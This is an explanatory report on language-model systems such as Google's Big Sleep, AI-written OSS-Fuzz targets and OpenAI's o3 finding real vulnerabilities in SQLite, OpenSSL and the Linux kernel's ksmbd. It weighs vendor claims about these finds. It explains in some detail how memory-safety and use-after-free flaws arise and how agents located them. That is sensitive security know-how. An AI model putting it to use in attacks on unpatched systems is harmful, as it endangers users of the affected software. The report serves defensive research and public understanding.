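# AI systems finding real software flaws, 2024–2025, and what chatbot users did not see

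## Software flaws, how they are found, and which AI results are at issue

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something it should not, such as give up private data or run the attacker's code. Programmers create these flaws by mistake. Criminals and intelligence services look for vulnerabilities to exploit, while developers and security researchers try to find and fix them. For decades, both groups relied on reading code and using automatic testing tools. Between 2024 and 2025, systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

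Four results drew most of the attention. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs contain. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. That summer seven teams entered fully automatic systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A system from the company XBOW also reached the top of a ranking on HackerOne, a marketplace for bug bounties, which organisations pay to outsiders for valid reports of flaws.

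### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and CVE numbers

Many of these flaws are memory-safety flaws, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. They are common in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to check memory access. For example, a program may set aside space for seven numbers but, given an unusual input, write an eighth. The eighth number overwrites whatever was stored just past that space, and an attacker who controls the input can sometimes use this to take over the program. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) cites counts in which memory-safety flaws make up more than 70% of reported vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and in Apple's and Google's operating systems.

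A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or uses it. Some organisations use the term more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, with totals of 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The SQLite flaw of 2024 is a zero-day in the broader sense but does not qualify for that count, because the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. The yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of how many flaws AI systems found.

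A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number that lets different parties know they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. For example, CVE-2024-9143 is a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library used across much of the internet. The number does not show how severe the flaw is or that anyone has built an attack.

### From suspicion to patch

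Finding a flaw starts with a suspicion, for example that a function mishandles negative numbers. Many suspicions turn out to be wrong, and a reported flaw that is not real is called a false positive. The next step is a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. An exploit, which is harder still to produce, is a working attack that uses the flaw to gain control or access. The attacker normally has to get past defences meant to keep a crash from becoming anything worse.

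In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested how often language models could produce crashes and exploits from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. A crash counted if the input brought down the old version but not the patched one. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that should have been inaccessible to the engine. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws and exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and two exploits. These are 2026 models working from flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, so the results do not measure the ability to find unknown flaws. They do show a gap between crashes and exploits that a headline obscures if it does not specify which a system achieved.

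Some real flaws never become practical attacks. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes one such flaw in Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files. Its proof of concept took 12 hours to run.

The last step is the patch, corrected code that protects users only after they install it. Xiao and colleagues call the delay between release and installation the patch gap, and they call a flaw that is public but still unpatched on some machines an N-day. Attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. The 2017 WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

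### How people found flaws before language models

Reading code is the oldest way to find flaws, and its success depends heavily on what the reader is looking for. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a code change containing two planted flaws. One leaked sensitive information through an error message. The other was the use of MD5, a method specialists have long considered broken, to protect passwords. Of the 33 reviewers who got no instruction about security, one found the leak and seven found the MD5 problem. Of the 41 told to look for security issues, 19 found the leak and 25 found the MD5 problem. Adding a checklist made no significant difference. The change fitted on one web page, whereas OpenSSL has some 626,000 lines, so a reviewer there must first decide where to look.

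Static analysis tools scan code without running it. The simplest, such as Flawfinder, search the text for functions that programmers often misuse. Others, such as GitHub's CodeQL, build a model of the program and search that for dangerous patterns. These tools cannot determine exactly which paths a running program will take, so their designers let them raise too many alarms rather than too few. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent and found that 328 were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so the false ones alone took about 55 to 110 hours. The best method tested, which combined a language model with further static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones.

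Researchers in static analysis have seldom studied whether attackers can exploit the flaws their tools detect. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 analysers, lists 43 papers that measured what share of alarms were real and only one that measured exploitability.

Fuzzing means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. A modern fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies those further. Developers usually build in a sanitizer, checking code that halts the program as soon as it touches the wrong memory. Someone also has to write a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the inputs to the function being tested. False positives are rare because every finding comes with an input that crashed the program. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers on more than 1,300 open-source projects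 and helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in its first eight years.

A fuzzer can't find flaws in code it never runs. GStreamer, the software that plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Its two active fuzzers reached about 19% of the code. A fuzzer can also run flawed code without triggering the flaw. GitHub gives the example of a division that fails only when one field equals exactly 4,312, which a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without hitting that value. Fuzzers also miss flaws that need an enormous input or several seconds to develop, because they rely on trying hundreds or thousands of small inputs a second. And they miss flaws that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, unless someone has written a special check for them.

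Fuzzers and static analysers together missed more than half of the 112 known flaws on which Hassler and colleagues tested them, in seven open-source programs including SQLite and OpenSSL. The 13 fuzzers found 43 of the flaws in ten runs of 48 hours each. The five static analysers raised about 44,000 alarms. Two researchers read the 424 alarms that lay in the affected functions and found that only 35 described the known flaw, covering 12 of the 112. An automatic comparison of alarm types with flaw types had credited the analysers with 40 flaws, only ten of which the fuzzers had also found, which made the two methods look largely complementary. Using the manual count, the tools missed at least 57 flaws, and more if the fuzzers had also found any of the analysers' 12.

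One early contribution of language models was to improve fuzzing. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how the OSS-Fuzz team had a model write fuzz targets, repair them when they failed to compile, run them, correct obvious mistakes and sort the resulting crashes. The new targets reached 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities, in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, CVE-2024-9143, had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, and no existing target written by a person could have exposed it. Google counts it among the first flaws in critical software "discovered by LLMs", which slightly overstates the model's role, since the model wrote the target that reached the flawed code but the fuzzer produced the crash.

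Fully automatic systems were already finding flaws in August 2016, when DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch flaws without human help, attacked one another and repaired themselves for more than eight hours. They worked on custom software that, according to DARPA (2016), contained an array of hidden bugs. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Communications of the ACM reported that the systems also found flaws that the designers had not planted. But the programs were small and ran on an operating system that DARPA supplied for the contest. When Mayhem later competed against human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON, it finished last of 15.

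### What an agent adds to a chat model

A chat model turns a prompt into text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act and check the results. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an early agent called Naptime, which later developed into Big Sleep. Naptime gave the model a code browser for looking up functions and where they are used, a Python interpreter for constructing precise inputs, and a debugger for running the target program and inspecting it as it ran. When the model reported success, a separate program checked whether the crash had happened. The system also made many independent attempts, because the researchers had found that a model rarely pursues several hypotheses well in a single attempt.

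They tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta. Meta's own test had handed the model a source file and demanded a bare answer with no reasoning, and on the buffer-overflow tasks, where the model must make a program write past the end of its allotted memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1. The results of the rerun show what each ingredient contributed:

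| GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tasks | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeated attempts alone helped fairly little. The tools and the room to reason accounted for most of the improvement, and with repeated attempts added, the model solved the whole set. The choice of model also mattered, as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21 with the same tools and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about applying these results to real software, because every test program contained a flaw and the model always knew how to reach it with an input.

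Language models suit this field well because an automatic check can test their guesses. A model can write endless plausible bug reports, and if a person must spend 15 minutes on each, a high error rate makes them worthless. When the test is whether the program crashes, a wrong guess wastes only computing time. A system that fails 99 times in 100 is still useful, provided that the check identifies the one success. Security people use the term "validator" for a check of this kind that is run before a report is sent.

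However, a validator is only as reliable as the condition it checks. In another group of CyberSecEval 2 tasks, some programs contained an unintended and very easy way to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score on those tasks fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Many serious flaws also never cause a crash. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices keeps running normally, so the validator has to test for something other than a crash.

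### How much of the work people still do

The phrase "found by AI" covers several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. For Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, Google Project Zero chose the program after Team Atlanta, a contestant in the AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious flaw in it. The researchers also gave the agent recent code changes as starting points, from which it worked its way to the crash. Choosing the target is a substantial contribution because, as Glazunov and Brand observe, much of security research is finding the right places to look.

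In other cases, the search is automated, but people read the reports before a maintainer sees them. Google's OSS-Fuzz team worked this way in November 2024. Hasnain (2024) quotes a passage from the team's post that lists working without human review as a goal it had yet to reach. This review can hide a high error rate, because outsiders see only the reports that pass it.

The systems in DARPA's 2016 final ran without human involvement from start to finish. But people had built them over two years, and the organisers had chosen the target software and made sure it contained flaws.

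### Main milestones, June 2024 to December 2025

| Published | System | Target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Naptime | Artificial test programs | Glazunov and Brand |
| August 2024 | Team Atlanta's cyber reasoning system | SQLite | Team Atlanta |
| November 2024 | Big Sleep | SQLite | Google Project Zero |
| November 2024 | OSS-Fuzz with AI-written fuzz targets | OpenSSL and other open-source projects | Google |
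| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Linux kernel | Sean Heelan |
| June 2025 | XBOW | Bug bounty programmes on HackerOne | XBOW |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep | SQLite | Google |
| August 2025 | Seven finalists' cyber reasoning systems | Open-source software in the AI Cyber Challenge final | DARPA |

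## Case report: Google's Big Sleep and the SQLite flaws

Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, built the agent Big Sleep to look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Google announced its first find, a flaw in SQLite, on 1 November 2024 and published a long account of the run that found it. Google announced a second SQLite flaw in July 2025, with very few details, and 20 flaws in other open-source programs that August.

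### Project Naptime

Project Zero's researchers started work on Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep, in mid-2023. They named it Naptime because they hoped to nap while it did their job. Glazunov and Brand described the system in June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo solved all of Meta's buffer-overflow tasks when given Naptime's tools and repeated attempts.

Smaller changes to the set-up also raised the scores substantially. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts. On a second set of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with a limit of 16 steps per attempt and 0.76 with a limit of 32.

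Meta's researchers had concluded from low scores on their own test that existing language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking. Glazunov and Brand replied that researchers could miss a breakthrough if they tested models without letting them reason or retry. Still, the two thought tools like Naptime had to improve substantially before they would matter to security researchers' daily work. Less than four months later, their team had found a real flaw.

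### The search for variants

Variant analysis starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones they missed. Google Project Zero gave attackers' success at doing this by hand as a main reason for the project. Exploits for variants of patched flaws kept turning up, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. The team also thought language models were better suited to this task than to an open-ended search, because it starts from a definite theory that another bug like the fixed one probably exists somewhere.

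For the SQLite experiment, the researchers collected recent changes to the program's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent the developers' description of a change and the altered lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google also offered to the public.

The search was looser than the term "variant analysis" suggests. The successful run began from a large change to the way SQLite plans its queries, but the flaw it found was only loosely related to that change. The researchers said this often happens when people do variant analysis too, because understanding one bug tends to lead to others. The change therefore mainly directed the agent to one part of a large program.

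### A position before the start of the list

SQLite numbers the columns of each table and passes a column's number to the code that plans a query. When a query sets a condition on a row's identifier, which is not an ordinary column, SQLite passes the special value -1 instead. Every function that receives the number has to handle -1 separately.

One function in generate_series, an extension that presents a run of numbers as if it were a table, failed to do so. The function subtracts one from the column number and uses the result as a position in an array of seven numbers. Columns 1, 2 and 3 give positions 0, 1 and 2, which are valid. The special value gives -2, so the program writes to memory two places before the start of the array.

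In the team's tests, this stray write corrupted half of a memory address the program was about to use to find its next piece of data. Such corruption can let an attacker influence what the program does next, so the researchers judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. The agent produced a proof of vulnerability, but the researchers did not report building an exploit.

SQLite's developers had written a check for this assumption, which halts the program if the position is anything other than 0, 1 or 2. Developers normally turn such checks on for testing and leave them out of the released program. The agent's copy had them on, so the check caused the crash. Without it, the program would have corrupted its own memory and perhaps kept running.

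The flaw was also less dangerous than SQLite's popularity suggests. CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024) reproduces the original bug report, in which Project Zero called the impact "limited". By default, generate_series is switched on only in SQLite's shell, a program for typing in database commands. SQLite is so widespread because other software contains its library, where generate_series is off by default. The developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before any official release included it.

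The bug report's credit line names Sergei Glazunov but not Big Sleep, and CXSecurity lists no CVE number for the flaw. A count of AI discoveries based on public vulnerability records would therefore miss the most famous one of 2024.

### From a wrong guess to a crash

Google Project Zero published excerpts from the successful run. The agent first read the code change and guessed that two of the planning functions might mishandle the conditions in a query. It looked through the surrounding code, then modified and ran the test that SQLite's developers had written for their change. The test failed because it needed an extension that the agent's copy of SQLite did not have.

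The agent worked this out from the error message and searched the code for a built-in table that could replace the missing one. It chose generate_series. A few steps later, it had a query that reached one of the functions it suspected. The program crashed, but in a different function, the one belonging to generate_series.

Until the crash, the agent had been vague about what kind of error it was trying to cause. It started with one idea, picked up others and ended with a slightly different bug, and the researchers thought the record of this read a little like a person's work. After the crash, its explanations became much better. The agent traced the failure to the special value -1, wrote a one-line query to test that case, confirmed that the query crashed the program and summarised the cause. The researchers considered the summary almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

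The agent found the flaw partly by luck. It chose generate_series only to get around a missing extension, and the substitute happened to contain the flaw. But it also had to run the program to find it. If the agent had stopped at reading code, as an exchange with a chatbot normally does, it would have ended with a vague suspicion about the wrong functions.

The model's familiarity with SQLite also helped. In many runs it used generate_series straight away, without looking up which tables were available, and the researchers remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. SQLite's code and documentation have been public for more than 20 years. A model would not have this familiarity with a company's private software, so success on SQLite is weak evidence of how the same agent would do on it.

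### The comparison with fuzzing

The query that triggers the flaw is short, and SQLite's developers and Google had been fuzzing the program for years, so the researchers looked into why fuzzing had not found it. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tested SQLite without the generate_series extension, so it never ran the faulty function. Another fuzz target included an older version of the function that did not have the fault. A third set-up could have tested the same program that the agent tested, but few people appeared to use it.

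The agent found the flaw in code that the usual fuzzers had not searched, because the faulty version of the function was too new for one fuzzing setup and outside the scope of another. The team's description of SQLite as well fuzzed is fair for the program as a whole but misleading about this flaw.

For comparison, the researchers then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program, with starting examples that contained both keywords the query needs. After 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core, AFL had not found the flaw. They then made the task easier by adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary, but it seemed that AFL would still find the flaw quickly only if it started from an example very close to the answer. Keeping the inputs that reach new code helped little, because harmless queries run through the same lines as the harmful one.

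AFL was not a strong baseline, as the researchers admitted. It alters inputs largely without following their grammar, so SQLite immediately rejects most of the altered queries as invalid. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. The 150 hours of fuzzing are also few compared with the hundreds of thousands that OSS-Fuzz has spent on some projects. The researchers did not publish Big Sleep's computing time, so readers cannot tell which method used less. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that the agent could find a flaw that a reasonable attempt with a general fuzzer missed.

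### Whether Big Sleep was first

The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* opened with the broader claim that no AI tool had found an unknown bug in the wild before. That claim is wrong, and the article later reported that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other types of vulnerability.

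One of those tools was Vulnhuntr, from the security company Protect AI. Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) covered its release on 24 October, a week before Google's announcement. Vulnhuntr uses Anthropic's Claude to examine Python code, then gives an explanation of each suspected flaw, a proof-of-concept exploit and a confidence rating. According to GBHackers' *New AI Tool To Discover 0-Days At Large Scale*, it found more than a dozen zero-days in popular open-source AI projects within hours. Some let outsiders read or overwrite files on a server, and others let them run code there. Python manages memory for the programmer, so these were not memory-safety flaws and don't contradict Google's claim, which was limited to flaws of that kind.

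The company ZeroPath had made a similar announcement on 29 October. Karger (2024) wrote in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* that its tool had been finding critical zero-days since July, including ways to bypass a login, in projects owned by Netflix, Salesforce and Hulu. Like Google, ZeroPath was describing its own product.

Google's claim to be first also depends on what "exploitable" means. Team Atlanta's earlier SQLite bug, which had prompted Google to choose that target, made the program follow an empty address. Normally that causes a crash and gives the attacker no control. But CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities, counts loss of availability as a harm, so an attacker who can crash a program at will has exploited something. By that definition, Team Atlanta was first. Google's claim holds only if "exploitable" means that the attacker could go on to take control,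 and Google's researchers had only judged that to be likely for the bug Big Sleep found.

Another team at Google produced a closer rival to Big Sleep's find. Its AI-written fuzz targets exposed CVE-2024-9143, a memory-safety flaw in OpenSSL, which is very widely used. The Hacker News (2024) described the flaw as a write outside the permitted memory that could crash an application or let an attacker run code. Google reported it to OpenSSL on 16 September, about three weeks before the SQLite find. The only reasons it does not count against Big Sleep's claim are that a fuzzer made the discovery and that Google did not announce the AI's part in it until later in November.

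The claim is correct if all its qualifiers are kept and "exploitable" is read narrowly. It marks the point when AI agents began finding one important class of flaw, but AI systems were already finding other zero-days by the summer of 2024.

### The other route: AI-written fuzz targets

The OpenSSL flaw came from a project Google announced in August 2023. By January 2024, according to Google (2024), fuzz targets written by its language model were reaching new code in 160 projects, but in many others the model could not produce a working target. Models tended to invent details of code they had not seen, so the team indexed the projects and added relevant definitions, cross-references and existing tests to the prompt. The team also let the model run and correct its own targets. Together, these changes raised the number of projects with better coverage to 272. In the most extreme case, fuzzing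 went from reaching 77 lines of a project's code to reaching 5,434.

Besides reaching more lines, the model's fuzz targets exposed a new vulnerability in cJSON, a small library for reading a common data format. The model had written a target for a function that already had one written by a person. According to Google, the same lines can behave differently under different settings, so a function can still contain undetected flaws after a fuzzer has run every line of it.

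In this project, the fuzzer does the searching, so the model doesn't have to predict where a flaw might be. Big Sleep had to identify suspicious code and write a few inputs to test it. The SQLite flaw is some evidence that Big Sleep's method can find flaws that fuzzing misses. OSS-Fuzz didn't cover the generate_series extension, and a new fuzz target would have fixed that, but Project Zero's 150-hour fuzzing run included the extension and still didn't find the flaw.

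Neither route had yet produced anything alarming. The OpenSSL flaw had a medium severity score of 4.3 out of 10, and OpenSSL published a fix a month after Google reported it.

### CVE-2025-6965 and the unnamed attackers

Google made its next SQLite announcement in July 2025. In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw "known only to threat actors" (attackers) and that Google had cut them off before they could use it (Walker, 2025). He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

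The flaw concerns aggregates, which are calculations such as sums and averages that combine many rows of a table. A query with too many of them could make SQLite cut a number short to fit the space reserved for it. According to the SQLite maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the program might then read past the end of an array. To cause this, an attacker has to be able to run database commands of their choosing. Every version before 3.50.2 had the flaw, so this time it had reached users. It also spread to other companies' software, and Siemens has since listed industrial products that contain it.

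Google's accounts of who found the flaw differ. In Walker's account, the agent discovered it. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that Google's threat intelligence group had seen traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the vulnerability. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The last two accounts are consistent with each other, and both give people a larger role than Walker did.

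It is hard to judge how difficult the agent's share was. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability. If the task was to compare two versions, the search may have been fairly narrow, since the differences would point to the places worth checking. Joyce did not say which versions they were or how much they differed.

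Google refused to give SecurityWeek any technical details (*Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*) and declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what clues they had left (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). SecurityWeek noted that there seemed to be no public reports of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in a real attack. The list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, contained no SQLite flaws, though the list is incomplete.

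Google, which assigned the CVE number, scored the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. That score is in the "high" band, below "critical", so the word "critical" is also inaccurate. Google rated the attack as complex to carry out. In its April 2026 assessment, CISA noted that a proof of concept exists but did not mention active exploitation.

None of this contradicts Google. An attack stopped in time leaves no victims to report it, and a company has good reasons not to reveal how it watches attackers. But Google is the only source for the claim that Big Sleep foiled an attack. Outsiders can check only that released software had a real flaw, that the flaw was fixed, and that the credit line lists the AI second.

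### Twenty flaws and the missing count of failures

On 4 August 2025 Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced that Big Sleep had found 20 more flaws. They were in open-source software for images, video, printing and other uses, including the video library FFmpeg, the image editor ImageMagick and the database Redis. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that a large-scale run of the agent had found the flaws, and that Google rated their possible impact from low to high.

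Google withheld the details because the developers had not yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders could check its claims only later. A few days earlier, Willis (2025) had announced a new disclosure policy for Project Zero, which Google would also try out for Big Sleep. Google would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, then give the developers 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If they met the deadline, users would get a further 30 days to install the fix.

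Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* carried a statement from Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra to TechCrunch. She said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and a human expert had then reviewed the reports before Google sent them. She did not say how many reports the expert rejected.

One Slashdot reader replied that anyone who submits 10,000 worthless bug reports is bound to have 20 real ones among them. The criticism is unfair to Big Sleep, which has to reproduce a flaw before reporting it, so most bad guesses never reach the reviewer. But the reader was right that 20 successes mean little without the number of attempts.

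The 2024 account has the same gap. The researchers described one successful run and mentioned others in passing, but gave no total. They did not say how many code changes they had tried as starting points, how many runs found nothing, or whether the agent had reported any false flaws. The account would be the same if one run in 20 had succeeded or one in 20,000. A small company or a criminal gang could afford to copy the method at the first rate, but at the second it might be practical only for an organisation with Google's computers.

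This also makes the number of flaws found a poor measure of progress. The one flaw found in 2024 came from an experiment on a single program, while the batch of 20 in 2025 came from a large-scale run across many. The agent may well have improved a great deal between the two, but the 2024 version would presumably also have found more flaws with more computing time and more targets. Google did not publish the figures needed to separate the agent's improvement from the effect of the larger search.

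Companies also choose what to publish. If the SQLite experiment had failed, Google would have had little reason to write about it, and other teams may have had unreported failures. A developer's own report is therefore much better evidence that AI agents can find real flaws than of how often they do. One real flaw, with an input that crashes the program and a fix from its maintainers, is enough to prove that an agent can find them. SQLite's developers could run the query themselves, so the proof doesn't depend on who announced it.

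Part of the August batch now also has support from outside Google. FFmpeg's security page lists a series of bugs under the tag BIGSLEEP, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The reports also added to the maintainers' workload. In *fuzzer and security issues*, one maintainer, Michael, wrote that a stream of reports, including Big Sleep's, had helped delay FFmpeg 8.0.

After Big Sleep found flaws in FFmpeg, Anthropic's Mythos model found more, including one that had been in the code for 16 years, at a cost of about $10,000. Google gave no cost for the SQLite run, though such a figure would let readers judge how practical this kind of search is.

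## Case report: a Linux kernel flaw found by asking a public model 100 times

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an experiment that reported how many attempts failed, a figure missing from Google's accounts of Big Sleep. He gave OpenAI's o3 model the same question and source code 100 times and counted the answers. In a larger version of the test, o3 described a Linux kernel vulnerability that Heelan had not known about. Heelan (2025) explained in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he used only the model's API, the ordinary programming interface through which developers send text to a model and get text back. He gave o3 no tools, so it was not working as an agent.

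The target was ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files with other computers through the SMB protocol. It accepts messages from the network and runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a serious flaw in it could give an outsider control of the machine. But Linux users have traditionally shared files with Samba, which runs outside the kernel, and one reader in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* asked who was using ksmbd at all.

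Heelan had been searching ksmbd for flaws by hand, as a break from building tools based on language models. When OpenAI released o3, he used the flaws he had found as a quick test.

### Memory used after the program has freed it

A program sets aside memory for data and frees that memory when it no longer needs the data. In a use-after-free flaw, part of the program keeps the old address and uses it after the memory is freed. By then the memory may hold something else. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899*, the result can be a crash, a leak of sensitive information or, in the worst case, an attacker running their own code.

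The known flaw in Heelan's test, CVE-2025-37778, is of this kind. When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session that points to a record of the user. If the client logs in again on a session that is already valid, ksmbd frees the old record and calls a function that should supply a new one. That function can return without doing so, and later code uses the freed record. To find the flaw, a reader has to work out how the session can already be valid, how the function can fail to supply a record, and which code still uses the old one. Heelan thought he could walk a colleague through it in ten minutes.

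Heelan's own fix, listed in the kernel's log as *ksmbd* (Heelan, 2025), dates from 7 April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3. The model is therefore very unlikely to have seen the answer in training, and it had no tools to look it up.

### The code and the question

Language models can take in only a limited amount of text and do worse as the amount grows, so Heelan had to choose which code to show the model. He wanted a rule that an automatic system could follow. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each command that clients send, such as "session setup" or "logoff". Heelan included the session setup handler and the functions it calls, down to three levels of calls. He added the code that receives requests, passes them to a handler and closes the connection. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

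The rule relied partly on prior knowledge of the flaw. Heelan stopped at a depth of three because that was just enough to include all the code needed to understand it. A system looking for an unknown flaw would have to guess the depth.

Heelan also narrowed the search through his prompt, which he published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, trace the path from the point where a request enters the code, and work out how an attacker could satisfy every condition along the way. He also told it to report nothing rather than a hypothetical flaw. A second file described ksmbd and the attackers it has to withstand. Heelan compared this wording to saying a prayer and had not tested whether any of it helped.

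### Eight successes in 100 runs

o3 found the known flaw in 8 of its 100 runs. In 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted the remaining 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102. He did not explain the surplus, but a run or two may have produced more than one report. The error is too small to matter for anything that follows.

He ran the same test on two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to support that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one experiment in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, because it would appear in fewer than one experiment in 100 if those two models were equally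 good.

The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. Heelan noticed that o3's reports read like a person's finished bug report, while Sonnet 3.7's read like a work log. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that Heelan had not given Claude separate space to reason, so it had to think while writing the report.

### The larger test and the new flaw

Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for all the commands together, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. If this worked, a search system could give the model whole files. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw once. A fall from 8 to 1 would happen by chance only about one time in 30, so the extra code probably made the task harder. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a similar drop with 2026 models on a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. GPT 5.4 recognised the flaw when given only the faulty function, but identified the right function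 in two of eight tests when given the whole file.

While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw in the logoff handler, now CVE-2025-37899. The flaw depends on a client having two simultaneous connections to the same session, which SMB has allowed since version 3.0. ksmbd handles the connections in separate threads, which run at the same time and share the session's user record.

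The second connection may be in the middle of writing a file when the first one logs off. The thread handling the logoff waits for requests on its own connection to finish, but not for those on the second. It then frees the user record and clears the pointer to it. If the thread handling the write uses the pointer between those two steps, it reads memory that may already hold something else. If it uses the pointer after it has been cleared, it crashes. ksmbd counts the requests using a session to avoid freeing it too early, but keeps no such count for the user record.

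The logoff code looks careful when read from top to bottom, since it waits, frees the record and clears the pointer. The mistake appears only when the reader imagines a second thread running between two of those lines. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of language models reproducing known kernel flaws, draws the same contrast. Reads and writes outside an array, like Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, mostly require tracking values and sizes, while use-after-free flaws require tracking how long an object exists across different parts of a running system. Heelan believed his was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw that depended on threads sharing an object in this way.

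o3's report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's own work. He had repaired the known flaw by blanking the pointer after freeing the record, which is what the logoff handler already did. A second connection could still use the record just before the pointer went blank. Heelan had exploited this property of SMB in an earlier bug but did not think of it when writing the repair. When he went back through o3's reports on the known flaw, he found that some proposed the same inadequate repair and others explained why it would fail. The remaining problem has its own entry, which Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37924 kernel* (2025) describes.

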